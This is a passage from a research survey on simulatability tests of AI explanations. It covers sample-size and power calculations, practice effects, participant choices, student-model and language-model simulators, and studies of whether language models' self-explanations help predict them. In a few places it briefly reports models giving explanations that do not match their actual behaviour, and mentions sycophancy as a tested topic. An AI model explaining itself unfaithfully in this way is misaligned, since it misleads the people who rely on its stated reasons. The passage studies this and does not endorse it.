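Most of the explanations in these experiments produced no statistically significant gain, either because they didn't help or because the experiments were too small to show that they did. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment will find a significant effect when a real effect of a given size exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, give an example in which 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30%.

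### How many answers a test needs

Suppose that people predict 63% of a model's outputs without explanations, which is about the baseline for film reviews in Hase and Bansal's experiment, and that explanations raise this to 68%. If one group sees explanations and another doesn't, the number of answers needed from each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.63 × 0.37 + 0.68 × 0.32) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,400

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual significance threshold of .05, and the 0.84 to 80% power. The middle bracket measures how much right-or-wrong answers vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, detecting a gain half as large takes about four times as many answers.

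This formula treats every answer as independent, but in practice each person answers many questions, and some people are better at the task than others. Dreyhaupt, Mayer and colleagues (2017), in *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, give the standard adjustment, which multiplies the sample size by:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

Here *m* is the number of answers per person, and ρ measures how alike one person's answers are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than answers from different people, and 1 if each person gets everything right or everything wrong.

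An experiment with 200 people gives an idea of how large ρ can be. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked people to predict how a simulated AI would label curves on a graph. Highlighting showed which part of the curve had determined the label. It was fully accurate for one group and overlapped with the right region by 85%, 70% or 55% for the others. Each person answered 20 test questions.

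With accurate highlighting, people averaged 69%, with a standard deviation of 23.7 points. If they had all been equally good at the task, chance would have produced a standard deviation of about 10 points. These figures imply a ρ of about 0.22 and a design effect of about 5, so the group's 1,020 answers were equivalent to about 190 independent ones. In the group with the least accurate highlighting, where most people did little better than guessing, the design effect was about 1.3. The table applies both design effects to the five-point gain.

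| Assumption | Answers per group | People per group, with 20 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| All answers are independent | 1,400 | 70 |
| People differ little (ρ = 0.01) | 1,800 | 90 |
| People differ a lot (ρ = 0.22) | 7,400 | 370 |

Questions cause the same problem, since an explanation may help with some more than others. Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) point out in *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* that adding participants cannot make up for having too few questions. Related questions, such as several edits of one review, add less information than unrelated ones. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) examines a reading test for language models with many questions about each passage, and shows that treating the questions as independent made the margin of error a third of what it should have been.

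A study can need fewer people if the same people answer the same questions with and without explanations, because only changed answers affect the result. If explanations turn 15% of answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong, about 780 pairs of answers are enough to detect the five-point gain, before adjusting for repeated answers. Pairing also removes the effect of differences in people's general skill, but not of differences in how much explanations help them. Brysbaert and Stevens say that detecting an effect of typical size in psychology requires 51 people tested twice or two separate groups of 99.

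### What the existing results can show

Hase and Bansal had between 179 and 320 responses for each result, and each response seems to be a pair of predictions. They had only about four people for each combination of data and explanation. They calculated confidence intervals by resampling both people and questions, to allow for repeated answers, and the intervals were about plus or minus 8 to 13 points. With intervals that wide, an explanation would need a true gain of about 11 to 19 points for the experiment to have 80% power.

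If the true gain were five points and the margin ten, the experiment would produce a significant result only about one time in six. Any significant gain would be an overestimate, because only estimates of about ten points or more would be significant. Card and colleagues warn that significant results from small experiments tend to exaggerate the true effect and sometimes get its direction wrong. LIME's gain of 11 points on census data may therefore be too high.

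The number of comparisons is another reason for caution, since some results can be significant by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Hase and Bansal reported ten comparisons by type of data and ten by type of test, so correcting each set separately gives a threshold of .05 ÷ 10 = .005. Their two significant results, with p-values of .014 and .032, are above this threshold. They are also not significant under the less strict Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg corrections, which *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, applies to every comparison. These are new calculations from the published p-values. Hase and Bansal did not report any correction for multiple comparisons.

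Some researchers argue against correcting for multiple comparisons. Baer and colleagues didn't correct their five comparisons, arguing that each addressed a distinct question. Their three significant results would all have remained significant at a corrected threshold of .01.

A non-significant result does not show that an explanation has no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, recommends methods that test for the absence of a meaningful effect, and Baer and colleagues used one. They decided in advance that a ten-point fall in accuracy (two more errors in 20 questions) would matter. When the overlap dropped from 70% to 55%, accuracy fell by 1.9 points, and they could rule out a fall of ten. When it dropped from 100% to 85%, accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the interval ran from a fall of 14.8 to a rise of 1.7, so they called the result inconclusive. They had planned for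 a standard deviation of 17.3 points but found one of 23.7 with accurate highlighting.

The negative results on explanations differ in the same way. For anchors on film reviews, Hase and Bansal's interval runs from a loss of about 8 points to a gain of about 11, so anchors could still be quite useful. The hotel-review experiment by Arora and colleagues is more informative, because none of its intervals for the five explanations extends above a gain of 9 points. These intervals may be too narrow, because the statistical model accounts for which set of reviews people saw but not for differences between individuals. But average accuracy was close to chance, so individuals may not have differed much.

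### Testing the same people twice

When people answer the same questions before and after seeing explanations, as in Hase and Bansal's experiment, some of the improvement may be a practice effect, meaning that it comes from repetition alone.

Practice effects are well documented in tests of mental ability. A review of automatically generated test questions, *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake an identical test and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* suggests that people who recognise a question may remember their answer, feel less anxious or find it easier to apply a strategy. Predicting a model is a different task, so the effect may differ in size. If it were the same size, and scores had the smallest spread found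 in any of Baer and colleagues' groups, practice alone would add about five points.

Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test may contain a practice effect. All five explanations had positive estimated gains, averaging about six points, even though they had little in common. They may all have helped a little, or a second look at the same question may have helped by itself. The average gain was close to zero in the forward test, where the strain on people's memory may have cancelled out any benefit from practice or the explanations.

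Regression to the mean can also look like a gain. If a group does badly in the first round partly through bad luck, it will probably do better in the second whatever it sees in between. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the largest gains came from groups whose baseline accuracy was above average or, in one case, within 1.15 points of it. They also used a statistical model that pulled unusually low baselines towards the average. Bad luck at baseline therefore probably doesn't explain their main results, but these checks don't address practice effects.

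One solution is to use separate groups, as Arora and colleagues did. Another is to have a comparison group take the second round without explanations. *CoAX* (2026), a forward simulation study with 335 participants, does both. Each person saw only one type of explanation or none, and those who saw none took both test phases unaided. If accuracy rose from 63% to 70% in a group with explanations and from 63% to 67% in a group that repeated the test without them, the explanations would account for three of the seven points gained.

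This comparison needs more data because chance affects the change in both groups. Under the assumptions above, detecting a five-point gain would take about 1,550 pairs of answers in each group, instead of 780 in a single group. A third group could receive explanations with no useful content, as in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), to check whether people improve just because they have something extra to read.

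### Who takes part

Hase and Bansal chose students with some technical training because the explanations involved ideas such as conditional probability. The results may not apply to people without such training. Arora and colleagues used crowd workers, who are easier to recruit in large numbers but may know little about models or the subject.

Many explanations are meant for domain experts, but experts seldom take part in studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the vast majority of studies recruit non-experts and that most measure participants' knowledge only through self-ratings. It cites a direct comparison of domain experts and crowd workers as evidence that expertise affects the results. Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, note that studies have repeatedly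 found that people with a technical background respond differently to explanations.

Researchers sometimes act as participants, as did four of the six people in the chat-system study and the three who checked T5's predictions against their own. They understand the explanations unusually well and may know which result they are hoping for. Their answers can show what a careful expert could learn from an explanation, but don't reliably show how much it would help anyone else.

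Researchers also decide whose answers to keep. *CoAX* excluded 165 people who failed a comprehension check, about a third of those who started. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), removing the 41.4% of participants who failed at least one attention check left the estimates almost unchanged. Participants in that study rated their own understanding and trust, so inattention might matter more in studies that measure prediction accuracy.

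The timing of a check matters too. Baer and colleagues screened people before assigning them to groups, so the screening couldn't make the groups different. Hase and Bansal tested whether people understood the explanation they would use. A check like this can favour a confusing explanation, because only the people who understand it remain. Hase and Bansal excluded only two people for low scores, so any bias was probably small.

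Payment might affect how hard participants try. Arora and colleagues paid $20 for a session of about 90 minutes, plus 10 cents for each correct guess and 20 cents for each edit that changed the model's output. Baer and colleagues paid a flat £3, and half of their participants finished in just over 12 of the 20 minutes allowed. Neither experiment varied the payment, so they don't show whether a bonus improves predictions.

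The evidence on training time is also indirect. Baer and colleagues' participants averaged better than chance by the seventh practice question when the highlighting was accurate, but when it was less accurate, the group averages never clearly rose above chance in 20 questions. Arora and colleagues gave people far more practice and found no clear gain in prediction, but their task was also different. Longer training may help only when the explanations contain a pattern that people can learn.

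### What to decide in advance

Many studies don't report enough for readers to judge these choices. Peters and Carman reviewed 220 studies of explanations published between 2012 and 2022, and 88% gave no reason for their sample size. About two-thirds drew conclusions about people or users in general. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) covered 121 studies, of which 81 had fewer than 100 participants and only 34 reported what participants knew about AI. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) found 21 quantitative studies with 16 or fewer participants, and only six of those studies acknowledged the small sample as a limitation.

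Some newer studies do calculate a sample size, but they base it on a conventional effect size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a "medium" effect and calculated that it needed 53 people in each of six groups. For a comparison of two groups, a medium effect is half a standard deviation, or about nine points if scores vary as much as Baer and colleagues expected. A study planned this way could easily miss a gain of five points.

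Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. An adequate simulation test would do the same and specify:

- **The gain that matters.** This includes the smallest gain worth detecting and the range within which the researchers will conclude that an explanation makes no meaningful difference.
- **The number of people and questions.** Kumle, Võ and Draschkow (2021), in *Estimating power in (generalized) linear mixed models*, explain how to choose both by simulation. Researchers generate artificial results many times, run the planned analysis on each set and count how often it detects the effect.
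- **The analysis.** It should allow for differences between people and between questions, name the main comparisons and state how it will correct for the rest.
- **The control for practice.** The plan should say whether separate groups or an unexplained second round will provide it.
- **The participants.** Researchers should state what knowledge people need and how they will test it, when they will exclude anyone, and how much training and pay they will give.

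## AI models in place of human simulators

Detecting a modest gain can take thousands of answers from people, and researchers have to collect them again for every new explanation method. AI simulators are far cheaper. For *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), researchers ran 24,560 versions of a simulation test with a language model as the simulator for about $7. For *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), by contrast, ten people worked 40 hours each to make predictions for 1,848 prompts. A cheap simulator also lets developers test many versions of an explanation method, or even train the method to raise its score.

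Tests with AI simulators are also easier to repeat, since another team can run the same simulator on the same items. This works best when the simulator's parameters are public. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley point out in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) that companies sometimes update the models they offer online, which can change the results.

Researchers use two kinds of AI simulator. A student model learns to predict the explained model by training on its outputs, often thousands of them. A prompted language model instead reads a few examples in its prompt and otherwise relies on its general knowledge.

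### Student models

Pruthi and colleagues' test uses student models. They compare the student to a graduate school applicant who studies past admission decisions. If the committee's reasons for those decisions are informative, they should help the applicant predict new ones. Highlights that the researchers rigged themselves mostly failed to beat the test.

The model being explained was a version of BERT that labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Each explanation method highlighted the 10% of words in a review that it ranked as most important. Pruthi and colleagues trained one student on reviews and the model's labels, and another on the same data plus the highlights. They then tested both on new reviews without highlights, which prevents leakage. Each method's score is its simulatability gain, which is how much better the student trained with highlights predicted the model's labels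 than the student trained without them.

The researchers had two ways of teaching students to use the highlights. One was to penalise a student during training if its attention weights did not fall on the highlighted words. The other was to train it to predict both the label and which words were highlighted.

To check that students could learn from good explanations, the researchers used reviews that people had labelled and highlighted. With 600 reviews, the attention penalty raised a student's accuracy at predicting people's labels from 75.5% to 81.5%. Predicting the highlights didn't help until there were more reviews. Accuracy fell as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlights, so the score responds to at least this crude kind of damage.

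The table shows how often three students matched the explained model. The two BERT students learned through the attention penalty. The BiLSTM, an older type of network with no attention weights, learned by predicting the highlights.

| Source of the highlights | BERT-base, 2,000 reviews | BERT-large, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 8,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 93.0% | 85.1% |
| Random choice | 92.4% | 93.1% | 86.4% |
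| LIME | 92.6% | 93.1% | 87.1% |
| Gradient norm | 92.4% | 93.1% | 86.9% |
| Gradient × input | 92.2% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| DeepLIFT | 93.4% | 94.2% | 86.1% |
| Layer conductance | 93.5% | 94.1% | 87.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 93.6% | 94.4% | 87.3% |
| Attention | 95.2% | 95.4% | 88.3% |

The explained model's own attention weights helped most, even though other researchers had doubted that such weights explain anything. They also did best with the BiLSTM, which can't use the attention penalty, so the penalty alone doesn't account for their lead. Across all combinations of student and training method, the rankings of explanation methods had an average correlation of 0.52. At that level, two rankings put roughly three-quarters of the pairs of explanation methods in the same order.

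The gain also depends on how many examples the student trains on. In a separate test on answering questions about a passage, explanations that linked phrases in the question to phrases in the passage raised a student's score by 7.9 points when it trained on 250 examples. The gain fell to 2.9 points with 4,000 examples and disappeared with 16,000, apparently because the student had seen enough of the model's outputs to do as well without explanations.

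Pruthi and colleagues also tried their film-review test on 30 crowd workers, who studied 40 reviews with highlights and then predicted the model's labels for 20 reviews without them. Their accuracy averaged 75% after studying random highlights, 69% after attention highlights and 68% after LIME highlights. None of these differences was statistically significant, and with about ten people in each group, only a very large difference could have been. The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the ranking of explanations found with student models.

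Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024), in *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, let students see explanations during the test too. They argue that this is safe because the explanations only pick out words already in the input. But the choice of words can give away the label, as Pruthi and colleagues' rigged highlights did. Explanations that paired related phrases helped these students most, perhaps partly because they leaked the label.

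### Training a model on what participants would see

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to choose explanations before running a study with people. Its method, SimEvals, trains a model, called an agent, on the information a participant would see, including the explanation of each test item. If the agent can't do the task with that information, people probably can't either.

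They tried it on three tasks:

- **Forward simulation.** The agent predicts the explained model's output.
- **Counterfactual reasoning.** The agent predicts whether increasing one feature would raise the output.
- **Finding data errors.** The agent judges whether the explained model's training data had a particular fault, in which the average age replaced some people's real ages.

For the forward task, Chen and colleagues used Hase and Bansal's results as the human comparison. For the other two tasks, they recruited 20 people for each kind of explanation. The explanations included SHAP, which divides an output into contributions from each feature, and GAMs, readable models that add up a separate curve for each feature. In the table, the agents for the first two tasks learned from 16 examples, about as many as people saw. For the third task, each question covered 1,000 records. The margins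 are 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | None | 82.3% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Forward simulation | Anchors | 89.2% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | None | 55.6% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | GAM | 53.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
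| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| Finding data errors | None (outputs only) | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |
| Finding data errors | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| Finding data errors | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| Finding data errors | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |

Agents and people ranked the explanations in the same order, apart from one tie, but the agents were much more accurate. The order of the counterfactual agent's three worst results reversed when it learned from 1,000 examples instead of 16, so Chen and colleagues advise researchers to rely only on large, statistically significant differences between agents.

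In the forward comparison, the agent saw an explanation of each test item, whereas Hase and Bansal hid these from participants. The agent could therefore learn to read the answer from the sum of LIME's weights, and it reached 100% accuracy after 100 examples. The agreement on the other two tasks is better evidence because people and agents saw the same information.

A later test used SimEvals on fraud detection. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) reports that the results generally agreed with an earlier study of people, which had found no significant difference between three explanation methods. But the samples were small, so this agreement is weak evidence that the agents could replace people.

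### Language models that predict from a prompt

*ALMANACS* tests whether explanations help one language model, the simulator, predict how another will answer yes/no questions. The questions cover 12 topics, including hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and requests for harmful information. They have no objectively correct answers, so a simulator can't succeed just by knowing the subject. Mills and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate scenarios with five blanks that could be filled with different phrases. For each topic, they kept the 15 scenarios that made it hardest to generalise from the examples the simulator learns from. Some phrases in the test questions didn't appear in those examples, so that simulators would have to do more than compare similar cases.

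GPT-4 was also the simulator. For each test question, it saw the ten most similar learning examples, each with the explained model's probability of answering yes and, in some conditions, an explanation. It then estimated the probability for the new question. If *p* is the true probability and *q* is the estimate, its error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

error = p × log(p ÷ q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q))

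A perfect estimate has an error of zero. If the true probability is 0.8 and the simulator estimates 0.6, the error is about 0.09 with natural logarithms.

Mills and colleagues tested two small language models and four kinds of explanation: written rationales, attention, integrated gradients, and similar questions to which the model had given a clearly different answer. Without explanations, GPT-4's average error was 0.10 for one model and 0.08 for the other. With explanations, it was 0.09 or 0.10 for the first and between 0.08 and 0.10 for the second, so no kind of explanation reliably reduced the error.

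Some individual effects were larger than the averages. Contrasting questions reduced the error on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, from 0.19 to 0.15 for one model. For the other model, rationales more than doubled the error on situational awareness, from 0.12 to 0.27, which accounts for most of the rationales' poor average.

GPT-4 could use explanations when they were good enough. Mills and colleagues built an artificial model that gave each blank a fixed weight, and wrote their own explanations of it. A rough description of how the blanks affected the answer cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30, and the exact weights cut it to 0.16. But these explanations described the whole model, while the four methods explained one answer at a time. GPT-4 may have had more trouble combining ten separate explanations into a general rule.

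*ConSim* tests concept-based explanations, which break a classifier's internal activity into components called concepts. The simplest explanations show the words that activate each concept most strongly and how much the concept counts towards each label. The test is a forward simulation with separate learning and test items. The simulator sees the concepts either with the task description alone or with the learning examples as well.

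Poché and colleagues compared five ways of finding concepts. The best was non-negative matrix factorization, which represents the classifier's activity as parts that are only added together, never subtracted. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, which compress the activity into as few components as possible, ranked below giving no explanation. Rankings were similar across three language models from 2024, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has shown they would be the same with people.

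When the labels had their real names, such as "surgeon", explanations made no clear difference to GPT-4o mini, the main simulator. The researchers suspected it was not using the concepts and was labelling the texts itself. When they replaced the names with labels like "Class_0", explanations clearly helped.

Poché and colleagues showed in their 2026 follow-up that hiding the class names created another problem. They made a fake explanation that gave each class a single concept, its real name. From this, the simulator can learn that "Class_0" means "surgeon" but nothing about how the classifier works. The fake explanation still raised accuracy by 13.8 points over no explanation, 2.2 points more than the best real method did. Most of the differences between methods appeared only when the names were hidden, so the rankings may partly reflect how well each method reveals the names.

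Language models can also simulate a single neuron, or unit, inside another model. In 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 describe what kind of text activates each neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. A simulator used the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each word in a passage, and the description's score depended on how well the predictions correlated with the real responses. Mills and colleagues cite this as a case where people could not check every explanation. The score measures how well the description predicts when the neuron is active, but not how the neuron affects the model's answers.

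### Whether AI simulators can stand in for people

An AI simulator can show that an explanation contains useful information even when people can't use it. Pruthi and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an explanation could consist of all the explained model's parameters, which would let another model copy it perfectly. They prevent this by allowing only formats that people can read and by using student models with different designs. But people may still learn less from a readable explanation than the simulator does. In the counterfactual task with LIME, the AI agent scored 94.5% and people averaged 69.4%, apparently because only some of them worked out how to use LIME's weights.

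People can also be distracted or biased in ways that an AI simulator isn't. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, gives cognitive biases as one reason simulation can't yet replace human evaluation. In the apartment study, people predicted the eight-feature model less accurately when they could see its weights. A student model trained on the same weights would probably have used them to calculate the price.

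Simulators can also miss things that help people. When researchers checked leakage-adjusted simulatability against their own judgement, they found that T5 had overlooked many explanations that gave the answer away. In *ALMANACS*, rationales and highlighted words helped people predict answers about hiring, but didn't help GPT-4. GPT-4 already predicted almost everything in that comparison better than people did, so it had less to gain. Mills and colleagues conclude that an explanation may help people even when it doesn't help GPT-4. Screening explanations with a strong simulator could therefore reject some useful ones.

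A language model may also be so good at the task itself that its score shows little about the explanation. In the 2026 follow-up to *ConSim*, a classifier sorted biographies by occupation. One method described the concept for dentists with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the label. The simulator scored 71.2% with both methods when choosing between dentists, physicians and surgeons. On one set of film reviews, the classifier was wrong on half of the items. Simulators given only the task and the label names matched the true labels more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier no better than chance. Telling a simulator to reproduce another classifier's outputs, even when its own answer would differ, generally lowered its score.

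Kenny and colleagues argue that a simulator can still rank explanations correctly, even if its accuracy is far from that of people. For two explanations, A and B, the order is safe if:

|simulator's error on A − simulator's error on B| < |people's score with A − people's score with B|

In one study, people scored 63.6% after seeing counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after seeing causal ones. A simulator that scores 20 points higher than people with both types will rank them correctly, but one that scores 20 points higher with counterfactual explanations and 23 points higher with causal ones will reverse the ranking. Simulators are therefore most likely to get small differences between explanations wrong, and these are also the differences that need the most human participants to detect.

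Earlier evidence came mostly from single studies. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven language models to repeat one experiment on counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of its conclusions, but some matched the human results more closely than others. Kenny and colleagues later tested 14 models on adapted versions of five human studies. Rank correlation with the human results averaged 0.65 and ranged from 0.31 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini.

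Only one of the five resembles a simulation test. In the original, people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol with counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or neither. Eight of the 14 models ranked these three conditions in the same order as the human results, and five more had a positive correlation with them. This is better than chance, but a random order of three conditions would match one time in six, and related models may share tendencies. The models also took a different test, with invented data and unnamed features, because they were likely to know the real formula for blood alcohol.

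The choice of simulator can affect how much an explanation helps, and even whether it helps or hurts. In Pruthi and colleagues' experiments, attention raised the accuracy of the BERT-base student by at most 2.6 points, but the weaker BiLSTM gained 7 points when it trained on 4,000 reviews. A weaker simulator has more room to improve, but it may also be unable to use an explanation. In 2026, Poché and colleagues tested four language models and found that concepts typically raised the accuracy of three of them by one to three points. The weakest, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse with every kind of explanation. All four were fairly small and answered without reasoning first, so stronger models may behave differently.

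Poché and colleagues recommend using several simulators and reporting each one's results. This guards against the quirks of one model, but not against a shortcut they all take. The three models that benefited from concepts gave the same answer about 85% of the time. On the film reviews, they agreed largely because they were all labelling the reviews themselves.

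## Whether language models' explanations of themselves help predict them

*ALMANACS* found that GPT-4 did not reliably get better at predicting two small models when it was given their self-explanations, the reasons they gave for their own answers. Later studies of larger models found clear gains when AI simulators made the predictions, but Hong and Roth found a gain of only two percentage points for people.

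### Precision without a baseline

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen et al., 2023) was the first study to run counterfactual simulation tests on free-text explanations. It tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has long since replaced. People selected the follow-up questions whose answers they could infer from an explanation, then predicted how the model would answer them.

In one example, someone asks GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 says yes, explaining that most people in Morocco are Muslim and don't commonly eat pork, which includes bacon. People would then expect it to say yes when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. GPT-4 says no, so a sensible explanation leads them to the wrong prediction.

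The study scores explanations in two ways:

precision = kept questions that the model answers as people expected ÷ all kept questions

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of kept questions

If people keep six questions and GPT-4 answers five of them as expected, precision is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. Generality is higher when an explanation settles a wider variety of questions. For example, "Humans do not consume meat" would settle questions about more people and more foods than "Muslims do not consume pork".

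The table shows precision on StrategyQA, the set of yes/no questions, and on a second task in which the model picks the better of two replies to a post. A post-hoc explanation is one the model writes after its answer.

| Task | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Better reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

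People made the predictions for StrategyQA. GPT-4 made them for the second task, after the researchers found that it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Neither kind of explanation was consistently more precise, though the researchers had expected chains of thought to be, because the model writes them before answering. Explanations were less precise on StrategyQA than on the second task, even though the models answered StrategyQA questions correctly more often.

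Other participants rated the explanations for plausibility, meaning whether they were factually correct and logical. The correlation between plausibility and precision was about 0.01. Different people's plausibility ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other, so noise in the ratings doesn't explain the near-zero correlation with precision. A developer who trained a model to write explanations people like would have no reason to expect the model to become easier to predict.

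Without a baseline, we can't tell from these figures whether the explanations helped. The researchers compared normal explanations with ones in which they forced the model to argue for an answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2% with the forced explanations. A bad explanation can clearly mislead people, but an ordinary one might still be no better than none.

The procedure also needs changes for tasks with more than a few possible answers, since nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits each explanation into separate points and measures precision as the share that hold for a new output. Suppose GPT-4 Turbo explains that its summary of a news story includes the key event and a quotation. If its summary of another story includes the event but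 leaves out an available quotation, precision is 50%.

For medical questions, the points were the patient's details and the advice. If the model explained its advice by citing a runny nose and sneezing lasting more than three months, another patient with the same symptoms should receive the same advice. Precision was 81% to 89% for news summaries but only 51% to 59% for medical advice. Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that the test suits tasks that depend on skill, such as summarizing, better than those that depend on knowledge.

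Measurement problems may account for part of this difference. GPT-4 Turbo also split the explanations, and it did so correctly for 96% of the news explanations but only 57% of the medical ones. The researchers checked their scoring by showing the model its original explanation while it wrote new outputs, and precision rose to 100%. They conclude that the medical scores were low because the model didn't follow its own explanations. But the explanations may not have contributed much to the high news scores, because most readers would expect a news summary to mention the key event anyway.

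### Large gains for AI simulators, small ones for people

In January 2026, Hong and Roth added the missing baseline. They tested explanations from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama-3.3-70B on StrategyQA, using seven sets of follow-up questions. Each of the three models wrote one set, and the other four came from specific kinds of edit: replacing a key term, changing a word such as "all" to "some", adding background facts, or supposing a condition that should reverse the answer.

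Explanations raised the measured accuracy of GPT-3.5, the weaker AI simulator, by about 30 points on average, and that of GPT-4.1, the stronger one, by about 15 points. Chains of thought and post-hoc explanations gave nearly the same gains.

The researchers also recruited 28 student volunteers, who saw only GPT-4's answers and explanations. Each student first predicted answers without explanations, then with them.

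| Follow-up questions | Correct without explanations | Correct with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama-3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| Reversed condition | 36% | 40% |
| Added facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaced term | 76% | 80% |
| Changed quantity or degree | 82% | 84% |
| All | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The students' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, even though their accuracy rose by only two points. That gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, because the study had at most 700 pairs of answers, and detecting even a five-point gain would take about 780 under the assumptions used earlier. Some of the gain could also come from practice.

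Much of the gap between people and AI simulators comes from the scoring. The students had to guess every answer, while the AI simulators could say they were unable to guess, which the researchers counted as a wrong prediction. Explanations made the simulators guess much more often, which raised their scores even when their guesses were hardly more accurate.

The next table shows this for GPT-4's chains of thought and the questions GPT-4 wrote. The last column is a new calculation, which assumes that a coin toss answers every question the simulator declined to answer.

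| Simulator | Explanation | Questions answered | Correct among those answered | Correct among all | Correct among all, with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 56.6% | 84.3% | 47.6% | 69.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 91.4% | 88.2% | 80.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 76.8% | 86.0% | 66.0% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 91.9% | 88.1% | 80.9% | 85.0% |

If coin tosses replace the answers the simulators declined to give, the gains are about 16 and 7 points instead of 33 and 15. They might be even smaller if the simulators could do better than chance on those questions. The gain nearly disappeared when a simulator already answered most questions without explanations. On questions with added facts, GPT-4.1 answered about 96% without explanations, and GPT-4's explanations raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by only one or two points.

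A simulator that answers more questions without losing accuracy is more useful, but the students were tested for a different benefit. On the questions the students answered, people and AI simulators made the same prediction only about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Coin tosses would match 50% of the time, so the AI simulators' gains are a poor guide to how much people would benefit.

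The students also wrote down their reasons. They predicted well when the explanation stated a rule that covered the follow-up question. One student read that certain American school programmes give free or cheap lunches to eligible pupils, and used this to predict GPT-4's answer about who is guaranteed a lunch.

Explanations helped less when the follow-up question changed a condition. In one item, GPT-4 answered that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars couldn't replace the pins in a bowling alley. It cited the Oscars' shape, weight and purpose, and the damage they would suffer. The follow-up question asked about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. This change removes only some of GPT-4's reasons, and the explanation doesn't indicate which reasons decided the answer.

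Sometimes a persuasive detail in an explanation misled people. GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and one student took this to mean that it would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

### Newer models and real records

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models in January 2026, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Newer models have since replaced them, but these 18 were far more capable than the models in the earlier studies. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of inputs, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets contain records of people, such as patients, employees and bank customers, and the seventh contains dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five AI models, rather than people, acted as simulators and had to answer every item.

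In one pair, GPT-5.2 predicted that an employee would soon leave her job, and explained that the strongest reason was that she had been at the company for under two years. The second employee had been there for three to five years and had more education. All five simulators used the explanation to infer, correctly, that GPT-5.2 would predict that the second employee would stay.

Explanations raised average accuracy for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which the researchers propose as a measure of faithfulness, ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The table shows ten of the models. The numbers after Qwen and Gemma give their size in billions of parameters.

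| Explained model | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations | NSG | All five simulators wrong with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
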